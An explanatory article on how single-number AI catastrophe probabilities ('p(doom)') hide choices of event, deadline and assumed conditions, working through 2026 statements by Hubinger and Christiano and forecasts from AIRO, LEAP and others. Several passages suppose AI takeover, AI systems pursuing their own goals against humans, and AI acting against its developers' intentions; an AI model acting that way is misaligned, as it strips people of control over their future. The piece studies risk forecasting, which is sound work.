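# What single-number catastrophe probabilities conceal, and how to decompose them

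## What a headline catastrophe probability is

A headline catastrophe probability is a single percentage that someone quotes for a global disaster, such as a nuclear war or a loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI), usually without saying exactly which event they mean, by what date, or under what conditions. For AI, the informal name is p(doom), short for "probability of doom". AI researchers had traded such figures for years, but a much larger public learned of the practice in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

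### The statements of autumn 2026

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who announced on X on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Maxwell (2026) quotes Hubinger's full reply in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making an AI far more capable than people act as people intend). He considered the risk from present models low and was worried about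 AI that builds smarter versions of itself, a qualification that the British radio station Gaydio quoted but many other accounts left out.

Coxon's post had 110 million views within a day, and Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million by September 10. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed the warning, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that many people took Hubinger's post for a gaffe, or for fear marketing ahead of a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The writer Cal Newport treated it as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational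 treaty on AI.

Reporters changed the claim slightly. Maxwell's headline turned "more than 10%" into "10%", and her opening sentence added "without proper safeguards", a condition that wasn't in the post. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with a danger "this decade", which was Coxon's deadline, not Hubinger's.

Two months later, Paul Christiano gave an estimate for a different event, with a shorter deadline. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human ratings of their answers, and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. On November 9 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosts, by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) transcribes his definition of a takeover, in which AI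 systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition of a takeover does not require that. He put the "high" risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the true figure was lower because governments would intervene.

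A week after the lecture, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover in a single year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions.

### Where the term comes from

The term p(doom) seems to come from a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. It remained forum shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and another leading researcher, Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI. Journalists then started asking prominent people for their p(doom). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists answers that include 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At the low end, the AI researcher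 Yann LeCun called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Numbers are less vague than words about how likely a catastrophe is. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that "I'm optimistic" may mean a probability below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another. A number removes this vagueness about degree, but not about the event or the deadline. Some speakers mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term with no deadline, and that many people also apply it to nuclear war or climate change. King advised dropping the term and describing the class of events instead.

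### A credence, not a frequency

Hubinger's figure is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. An insurer can get a probability by counting, putting a driver's yearly chance of an accident at 5% because about one in twenty of many thousands of similar drivers crashed in a year. Nobody can do this for extinction by AI, because it has never happened and we have no data from similar planets.

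People usually explain a degree of belief, or credence, in terms of bets. *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of a spectator who thinks a team is 20% likely to win and so might bet at odds of 4 to 1 against it, even if the two teams have never met. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. A comparison with a lottery avoids the problem. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, one of them red. Someone whose credence in extinction within a decade is 10% thinks it exactly as likely as drawing the red ball on the first try, and someone who thinks it more likely has a higher credence.

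A credence is personal, but it is still subject to rules. Nobody can coherently give 10% to extinction by 2036 and 5% to extinction by 2050, because extinction by 2036 is also extinction by 2050. A credence should also change when relevant evidence arrives and not otherwise, although people's figures drift with whatever they are thinking about. A person can follow all these rules and still be badly wrong. Hinton, who has himself put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

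Part of the shock in September came from people hearing a credence, or degree of belief, as if it were a frequency. Axios remarked that inside an AI lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison is partly misleading, because an aircraft maker would base a 10% estimate on test results and flight records, which Hubinger doesn't have. Their absence makes his estimate less reliable, but it is no reason to assume a lower risk, since the true risk could as easily be above 10% as below it.

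### Why nobody can score the forecast in time

Ordinary forecasters can correct their forecasts by comparing them with what happens. If a meteorologist gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Forecasting researchers compute a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 30% forecast scores 0.09 on a dry day and 0.49 on a wet one, and a lower average over many questions is better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert predictions testable by insisting on an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the outcome. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test predictions about the death of all humans.

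Even after the wait, nobody can score extinction forecasts fairly, because anyone alive to compute the scores lives in a world where extinction did not happen. In that world the lowest forecast always scores best, whether or not it was the best judged. People could score forecasts after a takeover that left them alive, but the scores would come too late to be useful.

Survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover in a given year at 10% and another at 1%. They give a year without a takeover probabilities of 90% and 99%, so such a year favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If both repeat their forecasts every year, it would take about 24 such years to favour the 1% forecast by ten to one. Christiano's 50% forecast can be tested faster, because three years without a takeover would count against it by about two to one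 compared with a forecast of 1%. But his forecast applies only if development runs at full speed for those three years, so if governments slow it down, the forecast goes untested.

Tetlock is now trying to get around this problem. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project he takes part in, AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe and count the smaller losses. Harford reports that these forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. A good record on small accidents would be some reason to trust their forecasts of large ones, but it is untested whether that accuracy carries over, and an AI takeover may not resemble a bigger version of an accident that kills a thousand people. Harford doubts in any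 case that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to begin a serious conversation.

### The arithmetic

Credences follow the same rules as other probabilities, and the rules make it possible to take a headline figure apart.

The conditional probability of A given B, in symbols P(A|B), is the probability of A on the assumption that B is true. It equals the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B:

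P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

For example, Christiano said in his interview that if development does not slow, there is about a 1/3 chance of superintelligence within a year and a more than 10% chance of takeover. If a takeover so soon would require superintelligence, then P(takeover | superintelligence) is more than 0.10 divided by 0.33, or more than 30%. Christiano did not state that figure, but his other two imply it, and it is about three times the 10% that reached the headlines.

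Read in the other direction, the formula becomes the multiplication rule. The probability of a whole chain of steps is the probability of the opening step, times the probability of the next step given that one, and so on:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI capable of taking over will arrive, a 40% chance that it will try to if it arrives, and a 50% chance that it will succeed if it tries. Their p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. Another person might put the same three steps at 80%, 50% and 25%, which also multiply to 0.10. The two would report the same p(doom) but disagree about every step, and they would probably want different things done about the risk.

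When an outcome can happen under several different conditions, the law of total probability weights its probability under each condition by how likely that condition is, then adds the results. Suppose, purely for illustration, that full-speed development has a 60% chance of happening, and that the risk of takeover is 20% if governments intervene instead. Using Christiano's 50% risk for full-speed development, the overall probability of takeover is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. This 38% is an average of two quite different risks and isn't the risk in either future. It would fall if the speaker thought government intervention more likely, even without learning anything new about AI.

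Odds are the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. They are convenient because you can update them on new evidence by multiplying. If a finding is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not, odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The same finding would move someone who started at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to only about 3%, so two people can update correctly on the same evidence and still have very different probabilities.

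For a group, it also matters whether the figure is the mean (the total divided by the number of people) or the median (the middle answer when the answers are ranked). If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the mean is 20% and the median is 5%, mostly because of one respondent. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment (a loss of humanity's control over its own future), within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%. A journalist could accurately quote either figure as what AI researchers believe.

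### The choices inside the number

A complete statement of a catastrophe probability has the form

P(event by date | conditions, evidence)

The event and the deadline are to the left of the bar, and the speaker's assumptions, such as the pace of development or the response of governments, are to the right, along with the evidence and reasoning behind the number. The statements of autumn 2026 specify these parts to varying degrees.

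| Statement | Event | Deadline | Assumed conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | None stated | More than 10% |
| Christiano, lecture | AI takeover | November 2029 | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Christiano, interview | AI takeover | November 2027 | None fixed | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, interview | AI takeover | November 2027 | Full speed, no precautions that slow it | Significantly more than 10% |

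The table leaves out two further choices because neither man spelled them out. One is how much the speaker trusts the reasoning behind the number, and whether the number already allows for that reasoning being wrong. The other is whose opinions went into the number. Hinton showed both in 2024, when he said that his own impression of the risk was above 50% but that he lowered his estimate to 10–20% after taking account of people who disagreed with him. Hubinger wrote "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" for the 10%, so the percentage was his own and not Anthropic's.

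## What counts as the catastrophe

Hubinger gave a probability of extinction and Christiano gave a probability of takeover, yet newspapers reported both as forecasts of doom. Axios described "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI as a weapon to AI systems escaping human control. The word also covers several different outcomes at the end of those paths:

- Extinction: no living human remains.
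- Mass death: a stated share of humanity dies. Forecasters often use 10%, or roughly 800 million people.
- Irreversible collapse: people survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment: humanity loses control over its future and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may still be numerous and well off.
- Loss of most of humanity's potential: something permanently rules out most of the good futures that humanity could have had. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord count this, along with extinction, as an existential catastrophe.

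The definitions of extinction, collapse and disempowerment follow *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which points out that permanence needs its own evidence. A society still in ruins after a century may recover in the next one. A death toll is a more practical basis for a forecast because deaths are easier to count, but it leaves out every future in which people lose control and stay alive.

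### Which events contain which

If every case of one event is also a case of another, the first can't be more probable than the second. Everyone dying is a case of half of humanity dying, which is a case of a tenth dying, so

P(extinction) ≤ P(at least 50% die) ≤ P(at least 10% die)

This holds only if the three events share a deadline and a way of counting. Some surveys count only deaths within a five-year period, so a slow extinction caused by low birth rates might never count.

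The probabilities in this chain can differ widely. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would need a further mechanism to kill all the survivors, because people live in so many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Some people think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but still put their p(doom) near zero, because they expect it to keep a few thousand people alive for study.

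Extinction and irreversible collapse both count as a loss of humanity's potential, unless successors, such as our distant descendants or other intelligent beings, would realise it instead. Whether disempowerment counts depends on a value judgement, because someone who thinks people could flourish for ever under benevolent machines may not regard it as a catastrophe.

Between mass death and disempowerment, no inequality has to hold. A pandemic could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in full control, and AI systems could take over without killing anyone. Nor does one have to hold between mass death and existential catastrophe, as a formula adapted from Sienicki and Sienicki makes clear:

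P(existential) = P(mass death) × P(no recovery | mass death) + P(existential without mass death)

Suppose there is a 6% chance that a tenth of humanity dies, and a 20% chance that humanity never recovers if that happens, so the chance of both is 1.2%. Adding a 1% chance of gradual disempowerment without mass death brings the total to 2.2%, well below the 6% chance of mass death, but if the chance of disempowerment is 10%, the total is 11.2%, well above it.

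Some forecasters give a single probability for two events joined by "or". On November 26, 2026, Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for serious risks, published a warning to his family. He wrote that without a deliberate slowdown, the chance that humanity "is destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" was similar to a coin toss. The probability of "A or B" lies between the larger of the two probabilities and their sum, so his statement is compatible with a 45% chance of extinction and also with a 1% chance. The headline *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) presents it as a forecast about survival, though a disempowered humanity might survive.

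Adding up the probabilities of overlapping events overstates the total. Suppose someone gives 5% to extinction, 3% to irreversible collapse and 10% to disempowerment, and counts extinction as a form of disempowerment because it ends human control. Their probability that at least one of the three happens is between 10% and 13%, depending on how much collapse overlaps with disempowerment. Adding the three figures would give 18% and count extinction twice.

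### Christiano's numbers in 2023

In 2023 Christiano published a list of his probabilities because people kept asking him for the chance of "a really bad outcome" from AI, and he had different answers to different versions of the question. He defined "powerful AI" as AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" as more than half.

| Event | Probability | How it breaks down |
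|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other routes, such as a permanent dystopia |

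A journalist could have quoted 20%, 22% or 46% as Christiano's p(doom). These were his probabilities that most humans die, that AI takes over, and that humanity ruins its future. The first two are almost equal, but only about half of each overlaps with the other. In 11 of the 22 percentage points for takeover, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. The same is true in 26 of the 46 points for a ruined future, so on these figures Christiano thought most people would probably still be alive if humanity ruined its future.

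The list has no figure for extinction. Christiano wrote the post to distinguish extinction from the death of most humans, but when he added up the 46%, he labelled the 9% "additional extinction probability". He had defined it as the chance that most humans die without a takeover. When a reader asked about this, he replied that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two probabilities were very similar.

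He also warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, and that readers should treat his figures as having "0.5 significant figures". The difference between 20% and 22% therefore means little. The gap between 20% and 46% is more informative, because it comes mainly from counting futures in which most people survive.

By November 2026, Christiano put the probability of takeover within three years at about 50% if development continued at full speed, whereas his 22% estimate had no deadline and allowed for efforts to prevent a takeover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's reasons for greater concern included hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

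### From "really, really badly" to extinction

Christiano chose his own definitions, but when a speaker leaves the event undefined, other people may define it. In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", with no deadline for either.

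Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", but that explanation came from the reporter and was not part of Amodei's answer. Axios' post on X described the question as being about the probability that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the answer as covering badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems" as well as existential risks.

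A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) opened by citing the Axios article for a much more specific claim, crediting Amodei with "a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades". He had mentioned neither extinction nor decades. Axios was still quoting his original words that same week.

The institute used the 25% to show that forecasts of catastrophe "vary wildly", and compared it with an expert panel's forecast of 2% by 2050. The experts were forecasting the death of at least 10% of humanity. If Amodei meant extinction, he gave a narrower event more than twelve times the probability. If he meant any very bad outcome, including a dictatorship or a loss of control with few deaths, he and the experts may disagree much less. His answer implies only that his probability of extinction is at most 25%. He also gave a 75% probability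 to a good outcome, which leaves no probability for a mediocre one, so he was probably using broad categories or speaking loosely.

### The AIRO forecasts

On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project with AI forecasters that Tetlock takes part in. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models, with only one from each model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute publishes each model's forecasts and the median of the four.

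AIRO's main event is a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The models forecast the probability of one by deadlines from six months ahead to 2100, both from any cause and from AI. They also forecast AI-enabled disempowerment as a separate event. The experts in the table belong to the institute's panel, which answered similar but not identical questions in May and June 2026.

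| Deadline | AIRO, AI-caused | AIRO, any cause | Experts, AI-caused | Experts, any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | – | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.3% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 2% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 5% | 10% |

The models made these forecasts on September 10. They revise them weekly, which may be why Harford reported a figure below 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050.

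For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6% and a mean of 5.25%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two add up to 12%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%. Three of the estimates were therefore between 4.5% and 7.5%, and Opus 5's was far lower.

AIRO also covers smaller disasters: human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents, and incidents of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. For these, the models forecast cumulative harm, and deaths, illness or economic damage alone can reach a threshold. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million in damage. A cyberattack that killed nobody could reach this threshold, but it could not count as the 10% catastrophe, which is defined only by deaths.

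Other surveys pair $100 billion in damage with very different death tolls. The institute's expert panel gave a median 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause either 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, defines an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. At AIRO's rate, $100 billion would be equivalent to about 45,000 deaths.

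High probabilities are less surprising when economic damage alone can meet the threshold. The MIT experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The institute's panel put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Anyone who compared the two percentages without the definitions might think the MIT experts were more than thirty times as worried as the panel.

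### When AI counts as the cause

AIRO counts a catastrophe as AI-caused if AI was the proximate cause, meaning the most direct one. Suppose a new virus kills a billion people. If an AI system designed and released it on its own initiative, AI was clearly the proximate cause. If terrorists released a virus that they could not have designed without an AI model, AI was an enabling cause, because the attack depended on it but people chose to carry it out. Or AI may only have increased the risk, for example by making laboratory work cheaper for everyone, in which case nobody could tell whether this attack would have happened anyway.

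Forecasters who agree about the future can give different probabilities for an AI-caused catastrophe if they define "AI-caused" differently. Suppose AI raises the chance of a deliberately caused pandemic from 1% to 3% over some period, entirely by helping human attackers. A forecaster who counts only proximate causes may put the AI-caused risk near zero, while one who counts any risk that AI adds would put it at two percentage points, or two-thirds of the total.

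Christiano had to make the same choice in 2023. He thought AI and other technologies might speed up change so much that something else, such as a war, could kill most people soon afterwards, and he wouldn't call those deaths "from AI". His breakdown puts the chance that AI kills most humans within ten years at 11% if only takeovers count and up to 20% if these other deaths count too.

Experts surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also disagreed about how much catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. The median expert attributed about 67% of this century's risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. They disagreed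 partly about what "caused" means, which no forecast of how many people will die could settle.

Asking about a catastrophe from any cause avoids the problem, because forecasters need to agree only on the number of deaths. It also captures benefits that an AI-caused figure misses. If AI helped scientists stop pandemics, total risk could fall even while the AI-caused part rose. Comparing total risk under rapid and slow AI progress would give a better estimate of AI's net effect than either figure alone.

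### Whether to drop the term

King argues for abandoning "p(doom)" because its different meanings lead to different arguments. The term may refer to the probability that AI kills everyone within ten years, within two centuries, or shortly after superintelligence arrives. Someone who doubts the ten-year version may doubt that language models can ever match human abilities, while someone who doubts the last version may think superintelligence will be easy to align. If neither says which version they mean, they can argue about a percentage without realizing that they disagree about different things.

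Defenders of the term reply that anyone can define it when asking or answering the question. One defender's example is the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence. Another points out that 50% is alarming under almost any definition. Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their p(doom) on his podcast *Doom Debates*, thinks even a rough answer is useful. The physicist Max Tegmark told him more than 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball less than 0.1%, and Shapira found that this difference explained much of their disagreement about policy.

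The reply works well in conversation, where a listener can ask what the speaker means. The gap between Tegmark and Ball is also so wide that different definitions probably explain little of it. But most people hear or read these figures second-hand, without the definition, and can't ask for it. King's advice to name the event is safer for any number that others may quote, because "a 25% chance of extinction" and "a 25% chance of a very bad outcome" are harder to confuse than two p(doom)s of 25%.

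## Deadlines and assumed conditions

Two people who mean the same event still can't compare their probabilities unless they also share a deadline. The chance that a disaster happens by a deadline can only rise as the deadline moves later, so a 10% chance by 2030 means a much more dangerous world than a 10% chance by 2100. Forecasters put such figures on a common scale by converting them into a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet.

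### Hazard rates

Suppose the hazard rate is the same every year, and call it h. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years is that number multiplied by itself n times. So

P(event within n years) = 1 − (1 − h)^n

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used this formula to estimate the chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people within ten years. The group counted four in the past century: COVID, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the influenza of 1957–58. (The Spanish flu fell just outside the hundred years.) Four in a century is a rate of 4% a year, which gives a ten-year chance of 1 − 0.96^10, or 33.5%. Multiplying 4% by ten would give 40%, which is too high because it counts a decade with two pandemics twice. The error grows with the rate: at 20% a year, the formula gives 89% over ten years, while multiplying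 gives an impossible 200%.

The yearly rate in the formula must also count only new events. Samotsvety found 12 years in the past hundred in which pandemic deaths were above the threshold, but only four in which they rose above it from below. A forecaster who used 12% as the yearly rate would get 72% for the decade, which is far too high because it counts later years of the same pandemic as new pandemics.

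Nobody can count past extinctions, but the formula also works in reverse, and can turn a stated probability P into the yearly rate it implies:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Hubinger's 10% within ten years comes to about 1.05% a year. Christiano's 50% within three years, if development runs at full speed, comes to about 21% a year, which fits his other statement that the full-speed risk over a single year is significantly higher than 10%. Converting the forecasts to yearly rates widens the gap between them from fivefold to about twentyfold, though the two men were forecasting different events.

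### From "within the next decade" to "by 2030"

Axios quoted Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings, then one from Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, and Marks's was "the next few years". Only Hubinger gave a probability, which covered the period up to September 2036.

Some journalists then attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's date. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, kept the two separate and attributed the date to Coxon. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used "within the next decade" in its opening sentence but "within the decade" in its subheading, which could mean either ten years or the rest of the 2020s. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted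 Hubinger's sentence correctly but a few lines later described it as a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys us by 2030. By September 21, the date had appeared in an Irish Times headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The summary underneath put the chance of humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent".

We can estimate the size of the error by assuming a constant hazard rate. A 10% risk over Hubinger's ten years is 1.05% a year. Over the roughly 4.3 years from the post to the end of 2030, that gives a risk of 4.4%, or 3.4% if "by 2030" means before the year begins. The misquoted 10% is more than double either figure. Conversely, a 10% risk by the end of 2030 implies a rate of 2.4% a year, or about 22% over ten years.

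These are minimum figures, since Hubinger said "more than" 10%. Neither deadline is much use for the pension. Someone thirty years from retirement would want the risk over thirty years, which comes to 27% at 1.05% a year.

### When the danger depends on a technology

The 4.4% is a benchmark for judging the misquotation, not an estimate of Hubinger's opinion, because he doesn't think the hazard rate is constant. Manx Radio reported that he is worried about superintelligence, not present models. On that view, the rate stays near zero until superintelligence arrives, and then jumps. Almost none of his 10% falls before 2031 if he expects superintelligence in 2033, but nearly all of it does if he expects it in 2028 and thinks humanity's fate will be settled within a year. The newspapers might have been right about his opinion by accident, but nobody could have worked out his probability for the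 years before 2031 from what he wrote.

Forecasts for several deadlines show how the annual rate of catastrophe changes over time. The AIRO models' medians for an AI-caused catastrophe, which reach 12.3% by 2100, imply a rate of about 0.14% a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, 0.29% a year over the following two decades, and 0.14% a year in the second half of the century. We would expect such a rise and fall if a new technology brings a dangerous period. The rate could fall after 2050 even if nobody made AI safer after that date. If some possible worlds are more dangerous than others, catastrophe tends to come early in the dangerous ones, so a world that reaches 2050 intact was probably one of the safer ones.

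If the catastrophe can't happen without the technology, its probability by a deadline D splits into two factors:

P(catastrophe by D) = P(arrival by D) × P(catastrophe by D | arrival by D)

Suppose two people both think superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that it would do so soon after arriving or not at all. One gives a 75% chance that it arrives by September 2036, and the other gives 15%. Their probabilities of catastrophe by that date are 15% and 3%, a fivefold difference, although they agree about how dangerous superintelligence is. If both think it is 90% likely to arrive by 2100, they both give 18% for the century. To resolve their disagreement about 2036, they would need to discuss how fast AI is improving rather than whether it can be aligned.

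In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, asked about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

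The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so anyone who wants the plain chance of AGI by a given year has to multiply by 80%. A person who gave all the median answers, and who also thought AGI had a 20% chance of soon causing a catastrophe, would have these probabilities:

| Deadline | AGI has arrived | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 4% |
| 2050 | 40% | 8% |
| 2065 | 60% | 12% |
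| 2100 | 80% | 16% |

The institute's own heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and leaves out the assumption. The person in the table thinks AGI by 2050 is less likely than not, and their probability doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The second factor can also depend on the deadline, because harm may take time. Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2032 and its 20% risk is spread over the next ten years at a constant rate. The cumulative risk by the end of 2036 is only about 11%, so multiplying the chance of arrival by the full 20% would overstate the risk for that date.

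### Conditions that change the number

A speaker may make assumptions about the date of arrival, how fast developers go, which safety methods they use or what governments do. Adding or dropping one of these assumptions can change a forecast as much as moving its deadline.

Maxwell introduced Hubinger's figure as the risk "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger gave an overall probability, which already includes futures in which safeguards work. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance of proper safeguards, and a 2% risk with them. For the overall risk to be 10%, the risk without them must be 18%, since half of 2% plus half of 18% is 10%. If safeguards help at all, Maxwell's wording makes Hubinger's view sound milder than it is, because it presents his average risk as the risk in the worse case.

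The opposite mistake is to drop a condition that the speaker did state. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends giving at least two figures: the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques, and the risk all things considered. The first depends mostly on how hard the technical problem is, and the second also on how competently humanity handles it. One reader objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, because the techniques will have changed by then. The reader also expected people to give a high number for the hypothetical case and others to quote it as a forecast. Such misquotation seems likely, given what happened to Hubinger's deadline, but a single blended figure is no safer, since readers have to guess what it assumes.

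### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In the ninth wave of LEAP, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the risk under two assumptions about AI. The panel includes experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. In its early waves, it had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

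The question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the median expert forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for these scenarios with the panel's medians when no scenario was assumed.

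| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 5 |

The institute summarised the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is 12.5-fold. Yet 2030 has the smallest increase in percentage points, at 0.92, compared with 4 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. Campaigners and their opponents could therefore describe the same 2030 figures as a more than twelvefold increase in risk or as a rise of less than one percentage point.

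The ratio probably falls because the scenarios fix the pace of AI only up to 2030. The slow scenario has hardly any dangerous AI before then, so the risk is tiny, but progress could speed up in the 2030s and bring some of the same dangers. Other ratios in the survey rise with time. Experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to be 24% higher under rapid than under slow progress in 2026, 43% higher in 2028 and 52% higher in 2031. Any claim that rapid progress makes something five times as likely, or 50% larger, should therefore include a date.

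Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed in their written comments that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to make governments impose protections first.

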